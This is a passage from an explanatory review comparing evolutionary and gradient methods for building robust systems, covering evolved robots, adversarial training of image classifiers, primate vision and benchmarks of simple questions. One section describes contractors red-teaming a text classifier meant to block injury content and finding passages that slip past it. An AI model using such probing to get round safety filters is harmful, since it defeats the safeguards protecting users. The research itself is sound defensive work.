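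| | Right at least once in 32 | 74.7% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Right on a single try | 53.8% | 54.7% | 53.3% |
| | Right at least once in 32 | 80.0% | 78.4% | 80.2% |

GRPO does better on a single try, and ES does better when one success in 32 tries is enough. Ba and colleagues attribute this to variety, since GRPO tends to concentrate on a narrower set of answers. Variety helps if something can pick out the right answer afterwards, as in the diversify-and-filter approach. But part of ES's gain may be luck, because 32 varied guesses on a multiple-choice question will nearly always include the right option.

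When a single failure is fatal, the relevant measure is the chance that all 32 tries succeed, rather than at least one. A model that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 32 right only about 72% of the time. ES is better at finding at least one success in these tests, which is little evidence that it is better at avoiding a single fatal failure.

### Selecting networks for how well they learn

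All these experiments treat selection and gradients as alternative ways to do the same job. In animals, selection acts on what an individual inherits, and the individual then learns during its life. Midler and Vazquez (2026) imitated this division in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. In each generation, they briefly trained every network by gradient and scored the result, but bred the next generation from the parameters that the highest-scoring networks had before training. Selection therefore favoured networks that learned well, but nothing they learned passed directly to their offspring.

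On a pole-balancing task, the inherited networks at first did no better than untrained ones, lasting about five steps out of 1,000. But on a second task, learning which attributes belong to which plants and animals, 4,000 generations of this selection cut the gradient training a network needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148.

In the same study, a GA and ordinary gradient training each produced a network that kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in every test. But when Midler and Vazquez gave the two networks 10,000 randomly chosen situations, their responses followed measurably different patterns. Equal scores call for care because a normal test might never reach some of these situations, and so would not show how either network behaves in them.

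## Robots evolved to withstand noise and damage

The first researchers to evolve robot controllers tested each candidate on a physical robot. Most soon switched to simulators, which can test far more candidates, but found that a controller that works in the simulator may fail on the robot, a problem they called the reality gap. This can happen even after hundreds of generations of selection, so a long line of successful ancestors doesn't guarantee that a controller will withstand a slight change in conditions.

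Bongard and Lipson (2014), in *Evolved Machines Shed Light on Robustness and Resilience*, describe one way a controller evolved in simulation can fail on a physical robot. A simulator calculates movement in fixed time steps, and evolution can tune the rhythm of the controller's network to the length of those steps. That rhythm no longer fits on the physical robot, where the motors may be slower or the sensor readings may arrive later. Selection in the simulator does not remove such a controller, because the time step never varies.

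### Noise as a remedy

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding noise to the simulator would help. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across with eight infrared sensors. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved, including how much the readings fluctuated, and built a simulator from the measurements. The robot had two tasks, one to cover as much ground as possible in a small arena without hitting four cylinders, and the other to approach a lamp.

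For each task, Jakobi and his co-authors ran evolution in a simulator five times each with no noise, the level of noise they had measured, and twice that level, then loaded the evolved networks onto a Khepera robot. Every network behaved at least somewhat as it had in the simulator, but the match was closest when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. They judged the match by eye, and they acknowledge that the Khepera is easier to simulate than most robots.

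More noise isn't always better, because evolution can adapt to the noise itself. In *Evolving Robust Robots*, a small student project, Keane (2018) evolved four types of network to steer a simulated robot past obstacles to a light. One type, which had no feedback loops and had evolved with 10% noise, scored worst under normal conditions but was the only one to improve when Keane added noise to the test. Keane suspects that evolution had exploited the noise. The same type also scored best when the robot's left sonar sensors were missing, though its lead over the next best could be due to chance.

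In 1997 Jakobi turned the idea into a general method. The simulator has to be accurate only about the features the controller is supposed to use, such as the distance to a wall. Everything else varies randomly between trials, so a controller that relies on any of it does well in some trials and badly in others. The useful features also vary a little, which makes small errors in the simulator matter less. The method works because selection doesn't favor controllers that rely on unreliable cues, but the designer has to know which cues those are. If nobody thinks to vary the time step, controllers can still evolve to exploit it.

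### Circuits that worked on one chip

Evolution can overfit without a simulator too. In 1996 Adrian Thompson evolved circuits directly on a chip that software could rewire. He allowed 100 cells and no clock, the regular signal that normally coordinates a chip, and evolution found a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value, so they must have influenced the rest through the physics of the silicon.

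This made the circuit impressive but fragile. It performed worse when Thompson loaded it onto a different part of the same chip or took it outside the roughly 10°C-wide temperature range in which it had evolved. Thompson and Paul Layzell later scored each candidate on several chips held at different temperatures, and evolution then produced circuits that worked across them. Selection still rewarded whatever performed best, but a circuit that depended on the peculiarities of one chip now scored badly on the others.

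### Bodies that change shape

Thompson and Jakobi achieved robustness by varying, during evolution, the same conditions that would vary later. In *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, Bongard (2011) found robustness to a disturbance that never occurred during evolution.

Simulated robots with four or six legs had to reach a light 20 metres away. In the main version of the experiment, evolution went through four phases. In the first, each robot began its run with a legless, eel-like body and grew legs as it moved. Once a controller reached the light, the next phase began, in which the legs finished growing two thirds of the way through the run. In the third phase they finished after one third, and in the fourth the robot had full legs from the start. Four comparison versions left out some or all of these changes. Bongard ran evolution 100 times for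 each combination of the two robots, five versions and five light positions, for a total of 5,000 runs.

In every version, the final controllers operated the same upright body. Bongard tested each controller 100 more times while giving the robot slight random pushes, and those whose ancestors had operated growing bodies generally lost less performance.

Bongard thinks this is because the controllers had to keep working while the relationship between motor commands and sensor readings changed, and a push also changes that relationship. MacIver, in *Robots That Evolve Like Animals Are Tough and Smart—Like Animals*, gives the example of a dog-like robot that someone pushes down until its legs splay. It then has to move like a salamander, as its ancestors did. But the robots from the main version also moved their spines more and their legs less, a leftover from the legless phase, so a simpler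 explanation may be that their gait was harder to knock over.

The search algorithm can't explain the difference, because all five versions used the same one with the same goal. Tolerance of one kind of change did carry over to another in this experiment, which partly answers a question that the work on noisy parameters left open. The pushes were mild, though, comparable to a light collision or a gust of wind.

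The growing bodies also made evolution faster in all five tasks for the six-legged robot and in the hardest task for the four-legged robot. But when the body changed only between phases and never during a run, evolution took longer than with a fixed body, because each new phase suddenly gave the controllers a body they could not operate.

### How much variation evolution needs

In *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018), Pagliuca and Nolfi measured the effect of variation more precisely. In their main task, a network moves a cart back and forth to balance two poles on it, starting from random positions and speeds. The score is the average share of 1,000 time steps for which the poles stay up. It can't reach 1, because some starts probably make it impossible to keep the poles up.

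Each candidate had to balance the poles from 20 starts. Pagliuca and Nolfi varied how often the set of 20 changed, then tested the best networks on 500 new starts. They compared five algorithms. CMA-ES, xNES and sNES are cloud-based, like the evolution strategies that researchers use on humanoids and language models. SSS keeps the best individuals from among the parents and their mutated offspring. NEAT also evolves the layout of the network. The table shows average scores over 40 runs:

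| Algorithm | Same starts throughout | New starts every 25 generations | New starts every generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xNES | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| CMA-ES | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| sNES | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| NEAT | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| SSS | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

SSS is the clearest case. When the starts never changed, it kept networks that suited those 20 starts and failed on almost all others. Changing the starts every generation helped, but it also made selection depend more on luck, since a good network could be dropped after one unfavourable set. SSS did twice as well when the starts changed every 25 generations.

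The number of starts mattered even more. xNES scored 0.09 on the final test when each candidate had one start per generation, and 0.61 with 50 starts. With 1,000 starts the score fell to 0.52, because the total number of trials was fixed and evolution ran for far fewer generations.

The three cloud-based algorithms did best. Pagliuca and Nolfi had suggested beforehand that networks robust to changes in their parameters might also be robust to changes in their environment. This result is consistent with that, but these algorithms may just be better at finding good networks. NEAT, the only method that could change the network's layout, did poorly. Being able to change the layout didn't help on this small problem, though Lehman and colleagues consider it one of evolution's strengths.

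All the test starts came from the same range as the training starts, and the networks evolved to maximise an average. The experiment therefore shows how to evolve robustness to familiar variation and has little bearing on rare disasters.

### Controllers for altered bodies

Triebold and Yaman (2023), in *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, varied the robot's body, as Bongard had, but wanted controllers that would work on many bodies without adjustment. They changed the length and mass of a pole on a cart, or the leg dimensions of three simulated walkers, and evolved controllers on sets of between 1 and 64 bodies. They tested each generation on one body, then switched to the next body for the next generation. If progress stalled, the algorithm set aside the bodies on which the best controller did unusually badly and later evolved a separate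 controller for them.

Controllers trained on more bodies worked on more bodies. On the pole task, controllers trained on one body could handle 37% of a wide range of test bodies, and those trained on 64 could handle 69%. For the four-legged "Ant", the number of test bodies they could handle rose from 14 to 112, but the median score on its standard body fell from 1,482 to 562. A two-legged walker's average score on its standard body fell from 2,420 to 843, and its controllers could handle fewer than 30 test bodies no matter how many bodies they had trained on.

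The high-nesting birds in Haaland and Botero's model also did worse in normal times in exchange for protection. But some of the loss here may come from limited training time, because a controller trained on 64 bodies gets less training on each.

The method also has two limitations as a defence against damage. With 64 training bodies, the three walkers needed an average of 2.3 to 3.1 controllers each, so a robot would need some way to choose the right one after an accident. The legs also always changed together, as Triebold and Yaman point out, whereas a real accident may well damage just one.

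### Recovering from an injury

All the controllers described so far stay the same when conditions change. Animals often change their behaviour instead. A dog that loses a leg moves badly at first, then learns to run on three. Bongard and Lipson call the first ability robustness and the second resilience, which they define as abandoning a behaviour that no longer works and generating a new one.

A four-legged robot recovered from damage by evolving models of its own body. It made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted the same way. Next the robot made the movement for which the surviving models' predictions differed most, since this would eliminate the most models. Once it had a good model, it evolved a gait for the model and used it to walk. When the researchers detached one of its legs, no sensor registered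 the loss directly. But the old models no longer predicted its tilt readings, so the algorithm replaced them with models of the damaged body and then evolved a new gait.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, did most of the evolution before the injury. Their robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers specified each gait. They classified gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, repeats four steps:

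1. Pick one of the stored gaits at random.
2. Mutate a copy of it and simulate the result.
3. Work out which type of gait the copy is.
4. Store the copy if there is no gait of that type yet, or if it is faster than the stored one.

After 40 million repetitions, which took about two weeks on one multi-core computer, the map contained about 13,000 gaits. An ordinary genetic algorithm would have discarded most of these, because they are slower than the best. In MAP-Elites a gait competes only with others of its type, so an odd gait survives if it is the fastest of its type. This is close to what Lehman and colleagues call diversify-and-filter, with the injury as the filter.

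The simulator contained only an intact robot. After an injury, the robot tries the gait that the map predicts will be fastest, measures its speed, and corrects the predictions for similar gaits. If P(x) is the speed in the map for gait x, then after one test of a gait g, and ignoring measurement error, the new prediction is

μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, g) · (measured speed of g − P(g))

where k is 1 for identical gaits and approaches 0 for very different ones. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 m/s for g and the robot manages only 0.05. A similar gait, with k = 0.8 and a predicted speed of 0.28, drops to 0.28 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.08. A very different gait that the map puts at 0.25 hardly changes, so it now looks better. One failure can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits. The robot also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is uncertain, and it stops when it finds one at least 90% as fast as the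 best remaining prediction.

Cully and colleagues compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. These are the median speeds on the physical robot, in metres per second:

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
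| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

For the four injuries, the search typically took eight trials and 66 seconds. When Cully and colleagues applied the same kind of search directly to the 36 numbers, without the map, it found no working gait. They also tested a robotic arm with 14 combinations of faulty joints, and it usually recovered in under 30 seconds.

No leg broke during evolution, so this result is some of the best evidence that variety can prepare a system for injuries it has never experienced. The designers helped by classifying gaits according to how much they used each leg, which is useful when a leg breaks. But the results were similar when they classified gaits by six measures chosen at random from a list of 63.

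The robot needs to survive its failed attempts. If each trial had a 10% chance of wrecking it, only 43% of robots would survive eight trials. A robot damaged on a ledge would need a controller that could withstand the damage straight away, at least long enough to reach safe ground.

The trials also interrupt whatever the robot was doing. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) describes a robot that relearns to walk while it continues its task. It chooses among hundreds of behaviours generated beforehand, takes nearby obstacles into account, and doesn't need anyone to return it to its starting point. It recovered most of its ability to move.

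### Legged robots trained by gradient

Engineers who train legged robots by gradient have adopted much the same remedy as Jakobi, under the name domain randomization. In each episode the simulator draws random values for such things as the friction of the ground, the robot's weight and the strength of its motors. Training then maximises

J(θ) = E[R(θ, ξ)]

where ξ stands for the simulator's settings, R is the expected reward under those settings, and E averages over the random draws. Pagliuca and Nolfi's algorithms maximise the same sort of average, and Triebold and Yaman cite domain randomization as one source of their method. On this point, evolution and gradient training differ in how they update the network, but have the same strengths and weaknesses. With either, random draws seldom hit the worst combination of settings, which is why some engineers search for harmful disturbances on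 purpose.

A robot that must use one policy on both ice and carpet, and cannot detect which it is on, will tend to move cautiously on both. To address this, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots*, first trained a policy that received a summary of the simulator's true settings. They then trained a second network to estimate that summary from about half a second of the robot's recent movements and commands. The real robot has no access to true settings, so its policy uses the estimate. If the robot steps onto a slippery surface, its legs respond differently to the same commands, which changes the estimate and therefore the gait.

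This blurs the distinction between withstanding a change and recovering from it. The network's parameters stay fixed, as in Triebold and Yaman's controllers, but the robot changes its behaviour within a fraction of a second, without having to fall over first.

Later work applies similar ideas to damage. *AcL: Action Learner for Fault-Tolerant Quadruped Locomotion Control* (2025) describes a policy that lets a four-legged robot switch to a limp when one or two joints lose power. Training included joint failures, and the paper reports tests on a physical robot.

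*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) comes closer to the unforeseen case. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one policy on a huge variety of computer-generated robots, with strong domain randomization, and gave it a memory long enough to span several episodes. The policy could then control different real robots, including ones it had not trained on, and coped with added weight and failed motors. In extreme cases it fell at first and did better in later attempts. Cully and colleagues' robot also learns from failed attempts, but it uses a search procedure that people designed, whereas LocoFormer acquired its ability to learn from a fall through gradient training. This is strong evidence against the view that gradient training can only produce rigid specialists, although LocoFormer, like Cully and colleagues' robot, can learn only from falls it survives.

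Another approach is to build robots from parts that can work independently. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) built robots from single-jointed modules, each with its own motor, battery and computer. They found the body plans by searching over possible combinations of modules, and trained the controllers with reinforcement learning. These robots can keep moving after damage that would disable an ordinary legged robot, and even a severed module still works as a small robot. The robots are partly evolved, but their tolerance of damage comes mostly from the self-contained modules, which people designed. Most animals lack such independent parts, but they have tissue that heals. MacIver notes that robots lack such tissue, however good their controllers are.

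### Comparing the two methods

These results don't show which method makes robots more robust, because the robots, the injuries and the amounts of computation all differ. Cully and colleagues did compare their method with a policy-gradient method, among others, by removing each of the robot's six legs in turn, and they report that theirs adapted much faster. But their robot had a map that took 40 million simulated trials to build. And the policy-gradient method, which dates from 2004, is itself close to an evolution strategy, because it estimates its gradient by testing randomly perturbed copies of a gait.

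The closest study to a direct comparison is *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022). It tests how well simulated robots adapt to changed conditions using repertoires of behaviour learned by four MAP-Elites algorithms and four reinforcement learning algorithms that reward variety. The MAP-Elites algorithms did as well as the reinforcement learning algorithms, and sometimes better, and were less sensitive to their settings, but no algorithm came close to the best possible result on every task. Some of the MAP-Elites algorithms also use policy gradients to improve their candidates, so the study partly compares two ways of maintaining variety. Nobody seems to have published the simpler experiment of training one controller by selection and another by gradient, with the same robot, variation and amount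 of computation, and then testing both with the same damage.

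## Adversarial training of classifiers compared with primate vision

Adversarial training means searching for the disturbances that harm a system most and training the system on them. The disturbance is a learned opponent in games and a small change to a picture in machine vision, where researchers have studied the method most.

An image classifier is a network that takes a picture and outputs a label, such as "cat". In the 2010s researchers discovered that changes too slight for a person to notice could make an otherwise accurate classifier output the wrong label. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal of adversarial training as one problem inside another:

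min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y its correct label, δ a change to the picture, and f the network with parameters θ. L is the loss, E averages over the training pictures, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. SAM, the method for finding flat regions, has the same structure but searches for the worst nearby parameters instead of the worst nearby picture.

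For each picture, the inner search calculates how to change every pixel to raise the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and brings any pixel that has passed the limit back within it. After about ten such steps, the outer optimization adjusts the parameters by gradient to lower the loss on the altered picture.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence that a picture shows a cat, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero. Classifier A uses one strong cue, the outline of the ears, which measures 1 in a particular picture. Classifier B uses 100 faint cues in the texture of the fur, each measuring 0.05, so its total is 5. If every cue can change by up to 0.1, A's total falls to 0.9 at worst, and A still outputs "cat". B's total can fall by 100 × 0.1 = 10, to −5, so B no longer detects the cat.

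With a common loss, log(1 + e^−total), the two compare as follows:

| Classifier | Loss on the original picture | Loss on the worst picture within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A, one strong cue | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| B, 100 faint cues | 0.007 | 5.01 |

Ordinary training favours B, while adversarial training favours A. Random noise would hardly ever reveal B's weakness. If each cue moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the changes would mostly cancel out, and B would miss the cat less than once in a million tries.

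The example also suggests why robustness can lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. When a cat's ears are out of view, B can still use the fur to classify it, but A has no feature left to use.

The objective is pessimistic only about what happens near each picture. Across pictures it still takes an average, as expected reward does across runs.

### Robust accuracy and its price

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly after a standard set of searches for a harmful change within the limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks it for published models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of these models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each of three tests. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 consist of tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The limit is measured in brightness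 levels, of which there are 256.

| Test | Limit per pixel | Robust accuracy | Same model, unchanged pictures | Best ordinary model, unchanged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Part of the gap between the last two columns exists because the best ordinary models use different designs from the robust ones. Where Bunzel could compare networks with identical architectures, the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unchanged pictures, depending on the test.

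Progress on these tests has been slow. In July 2026 the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review from October, still lists a 2024 model with 74% as the best on CIFAR-10. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from adding image generators to adversarial training, which all the competitive models still rely on.

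The 74% model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Because of the inner search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training this model on 300 million computer-generated pictures took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. From hundreds of training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how robust accuracy grows with computation. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

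That is a billion times the computation Bartoldson and colleagues used for their own model, which is too far to extrapolate with confidence in the details. The extrapolation still suggests that scaling up existing methods won't close the gap alone, and they call for better algorithms and architectures instead.

### Beyond the training limit

Adversarial training also gives some protection against other disturbances. *RobustART* (2021) reports that it made transformers, a newer type of network, more robust to naturally occurring noise and to noise from the image-processing system. A mild version, which limited the adversarial changes to half a brightness level, also raised transformers' accuracy on unchanged pictures but lowered that of convolutional networks, the older type.

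But the objective doesn't cover anything beyond the limit, and a network can fail there, much as birds that nest just above the old flood level lose their chicks in a higher flood. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers on an unfamiliar kind of picture. They used an image generator to make 1,008 odd-looking pictures. For each picture, two of the classifiers confidently chose different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two categories.

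Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, which is about chance. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. This gap is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it looks, because the two classifiers that each picture targeted always disagreed. Exactly one of them matched any given person, so the average over all four had to be 50%. But a classifier with human-like categories would have done clearly better than the others, and none of the four did.

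The better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures. Nobody had searched for pictures that these models or the participants would get wrong, so the comparison treats both alike. On these strange pictures, the models agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with participants.

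An odd generated picture has no true label, so agreeing with people about it doesn't make a classifier right. But a category boundary that nobody else shares is a practical problem for a system that has to act among people.

### Worst-case changes and monkey neurons

Researchers long assumed that primate vision was far more robust than any artificial network, but nobody had tested this with images altered to target the primate. Guo, Lee and colleagues ran such a test in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022). They recorded from 21 sites in one macaque monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects.

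An algorithm can directly calculate the worst change to a picture for an artificial network, but nobody has the complete description of a monkey's brain needed to do the same. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict how the recorded sites would respond, used it to choose small changes to pictures, and showed the monkey the original and altered versions. They retrained the network on each day's recordings, and the changes became much more effective over six days.

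To compare neurons with artificial units, they divided the largest shift in a site's response by how much that response normally varies from picture to picture:

sensitivity = largest change in response / standard deviation over ordinary pictures

The size of a change to a picture here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all its colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size √3, or 1.73. Even changes of size 1 affected the neurons. People trying to tell whether a picture contained such a change were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

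The monkey's IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary network, which fits the common view of primate vision, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks. The neurons' true sensitivity may be higher than measured, because the search relied on an imperfect model of them, whereas the search on the networks used exact information.

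Each site responded more strongly to some categories of picture than to others. On average, a change of size 4 made a site respond as strongly to a picture from a category it normally responded to weakly as to one from its preferred category. At size 10, the altered pictures drove the sites to about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories.

This is strong evidence that gradient training can match or exceed the robustness of at least one part of an evolved visual system, but weaker evidence about what the monkey saw. Guo and colleagues measured neurons one site at a time, and suggest that the brain may correct such errors by combining signals from many neurons or at a later stage. A follow-up, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), shifted the activity of whole groups of neurons, which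 makes it less likely that combining their signals removes the effect.

The networks also had an advantage, because they had trained on changes of this kind, up to size 3. The monkey's ancestors probably never met such changes, since nothing in their environment would calculate which pattern of faint dots most disrupts a particular animal's brain. The monkey's tenfold advantage over an ordinary network is therefore probably a by-product of something else in how primate vision evolved or develops.

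Even if adversarially trained classifiers were as robust as primate vision, they might not work the same way. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks closely resembled one another despite their different architectures, but differed from recordings of macaque visual cortex.

### People shown adversarial pictures

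People can report what they see, so experiments with human participants test the whole visual system and not just single neurons. The results depend on how long participants can look at the altered pictures and on which network the pictures were designed to fool.

In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues used networks without adversarial training to alter pictures, then asked people to sort the pictures into categories. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' summary, the pictures misled people only when their viewing time was limited. People thus seem to share some of a network's weaknesses at a quick glance and correct them when they look longer.

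*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used adversarially trained networks to make small changes to images. People often saw the wrong category in the changed images, even with extra time. Images that fool a robust network are more likely to fool people than images that fool an ordinary network, so adversarial training seems to make a network's errors more like human errors.

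The studies used changes of very different sizes, which matters when comparing them. On Guo and colleagues' scale, for ImageNet pictures of the usual size:

| Size of change | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1 | Smallest change tested on the monkey |
| 3 | Training limit of the robust networks in that study |
| About 6 | Largest change that the ImageNet test in RobustBench allows |
| 48.7 | Elsayed and colleagues' test of people with limited time |

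The 2018 changes were therefore about eight times larger than those the ImageNet classifiers have to withstand. Guo and colleagues point out that if changes larger than 20 are allowed, somebody could fool people by pasting another object into the picture. The success of such large changes is weak evidence about whether people are vulnerable to faint ones.

### People judging the pictures that beat the best model

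Bartoldson and colleagues' model mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures after the standard searches had altered them. Three members of the research team then labelled these 2,629 pictures. Their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, compared with the model's 73.7%, assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly. This implies that they labelled about 64% of the difficult pictures correctly.

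Carelessness does not explain all of the people's errors. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the original pictures, and Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the altered pictures no longer showed the labelled object recognisably. Some had become ambiguous. In others, an object such as a horse now looked like a different animal, and most people made the same mistake as the network. Without these 727 pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. Part of the gap between networks and people therefore comes from counting sensible answers as errors, but most of it remains.

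The comparison is still unfair to the network, because the searches selected changes that fooled it and nobody searched for changes that would fool the three people. GPT-4 is a fairer comparison, since it labelled the same 2,629 pictures and was not the target either. It got 44% right, 20 percentage points less than the people did. That supports an advantage for human vision over a general model of the time, but there were only three human judges, all of them researchers on the project.

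Whether primate vision is more robust depends on the perturbation. People cope better than networks with changes designed to fool networks, and they agree with one another about strange pictures far more than networks do. The only direct measurements of how primate vision handles faint changes designed to disrupt it come from one monkey's neurons, and adversarially trained networks were at least as robust as those neurons. Nobody has yet searched as thoroughly for changes that fool a person's whole visual system.

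### A filter that should never miss an injury

In vision research, the limit ε defines which changes to an image count as adversarial. Most real failures have no such limit. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried adversarial training on a task where any text could cause a failure. A language model added one sentence to each short excerpt from a story, and a classifier had to block every addition that introduced a physical injury. Ziegler and colleagues treated a missed injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

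The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts, most of which described no injuries. Contractors then wrote passages in which somebody got hurt but the classifier missed the injury. Over three rounds, the researchers added these passages, automatic paraphrases of them, and further passages that contractors wrote with the help of a software tool. They trained the final classifier on the same total number of excerpts, about 11% of which were these added passages.

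The main measure was how long a contractor needed to find one new failure:

| Contractors' method | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the software tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Failures became about twice as hard to find, which is real progress, but they were far from eliminated. The remaining failures also tended to be milder. In the samples examined, the original classifier's worst failure involved a character who had lost a hand, while the final classifier's worst only hinted that somebody's father had died. But when the researchers searched with different methods from the contractors', they found more direct injuries that the final classifier missed, so it had become robust mainly to the kind of search used in its training.

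Most passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions. The training had fixed some weaknesses and introduced few new ones, so the contractors were mostly finding old weaknesses that the previous rounds had missed.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary story excerpts. Of 2,447 excerpts with injuries, the classifier missed two before the training and two after it. This low rate was largely due to a very strict threshold, which blocked any text with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%. The threshold also rejected a quarter of the harmless excerpts, but the language model could generate another continuation, and readers liked the filtered continuations about as much as the unfiltered ones. The same remedy isn't available for a system such as a self-driving car, which can't reject a quarter of the roads it meets.

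Two misses are also too few to measure reliability well. They fit a true miss rate from about 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, and a classifier twice as good could easily have produced the same result. Ziegler and colleagues called for better ways to measure very low failure rates, stronger searches and larger models.

### Questions that people find easy

Models have improved enormously since then, but even the best still fail on some simple questions. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving 18 models the 544 questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, which most people can answer in about a minute without any tools. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

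Kelly and colleagues report both the usual score, accuracy on a single try, and a much stricter one, the chance of getting all four variants right on four tries each. One error in 16 answers fails the family. The table shows three of the models:

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

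The five best models averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because it fails almost every time on a few questions and almost never on the others. Testing finds consistent failures like these more easily than random ones, provided someone thinks to ask the question.

An AI judge attributed about 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception, though questions with pictures made up only 58% of the exam. A second AI judge gave nearly the same share. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects, and many answers were off by just one. The pictures contained no adversarial changes, so these were errors in ordinary vision. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini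 4 Carbon's strict score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 on vision.

On a larger set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic tasks, at 76%. The order was reversed for the models. This would be expected if a long history of selection had made human eyesight especially reliable, but people also practise looking at things every waking hour, and the exam cannot separate the effects of inheritance and practice.

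On the final questions, people gave the right answer 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models did on a single try. This was despite Kelly and colleagues selecting questions in ways that favored people, keeping only those that at least three of four people solved and at least one model from earlier in 2026 got wrong. There is no human score on the stricter measure because nobody asked the same people to answer again.

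In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that made this one different, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with a changed rule. Such a change is a small distribution shift that comes without warning. The models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models, from three companies, got the same variant wrong, while they almost always answered the other three correctly.

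## Game-playing programs trained against adversaries and in populations

Many of the dangers an animal faces come from other living things, which also evolve. If hares become faster, slow foxes go hungry, and later hares have to outrun faster foxes. Biologists call this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Lehman and colleagues list this pressure as one of their four sources of evolved robustness.

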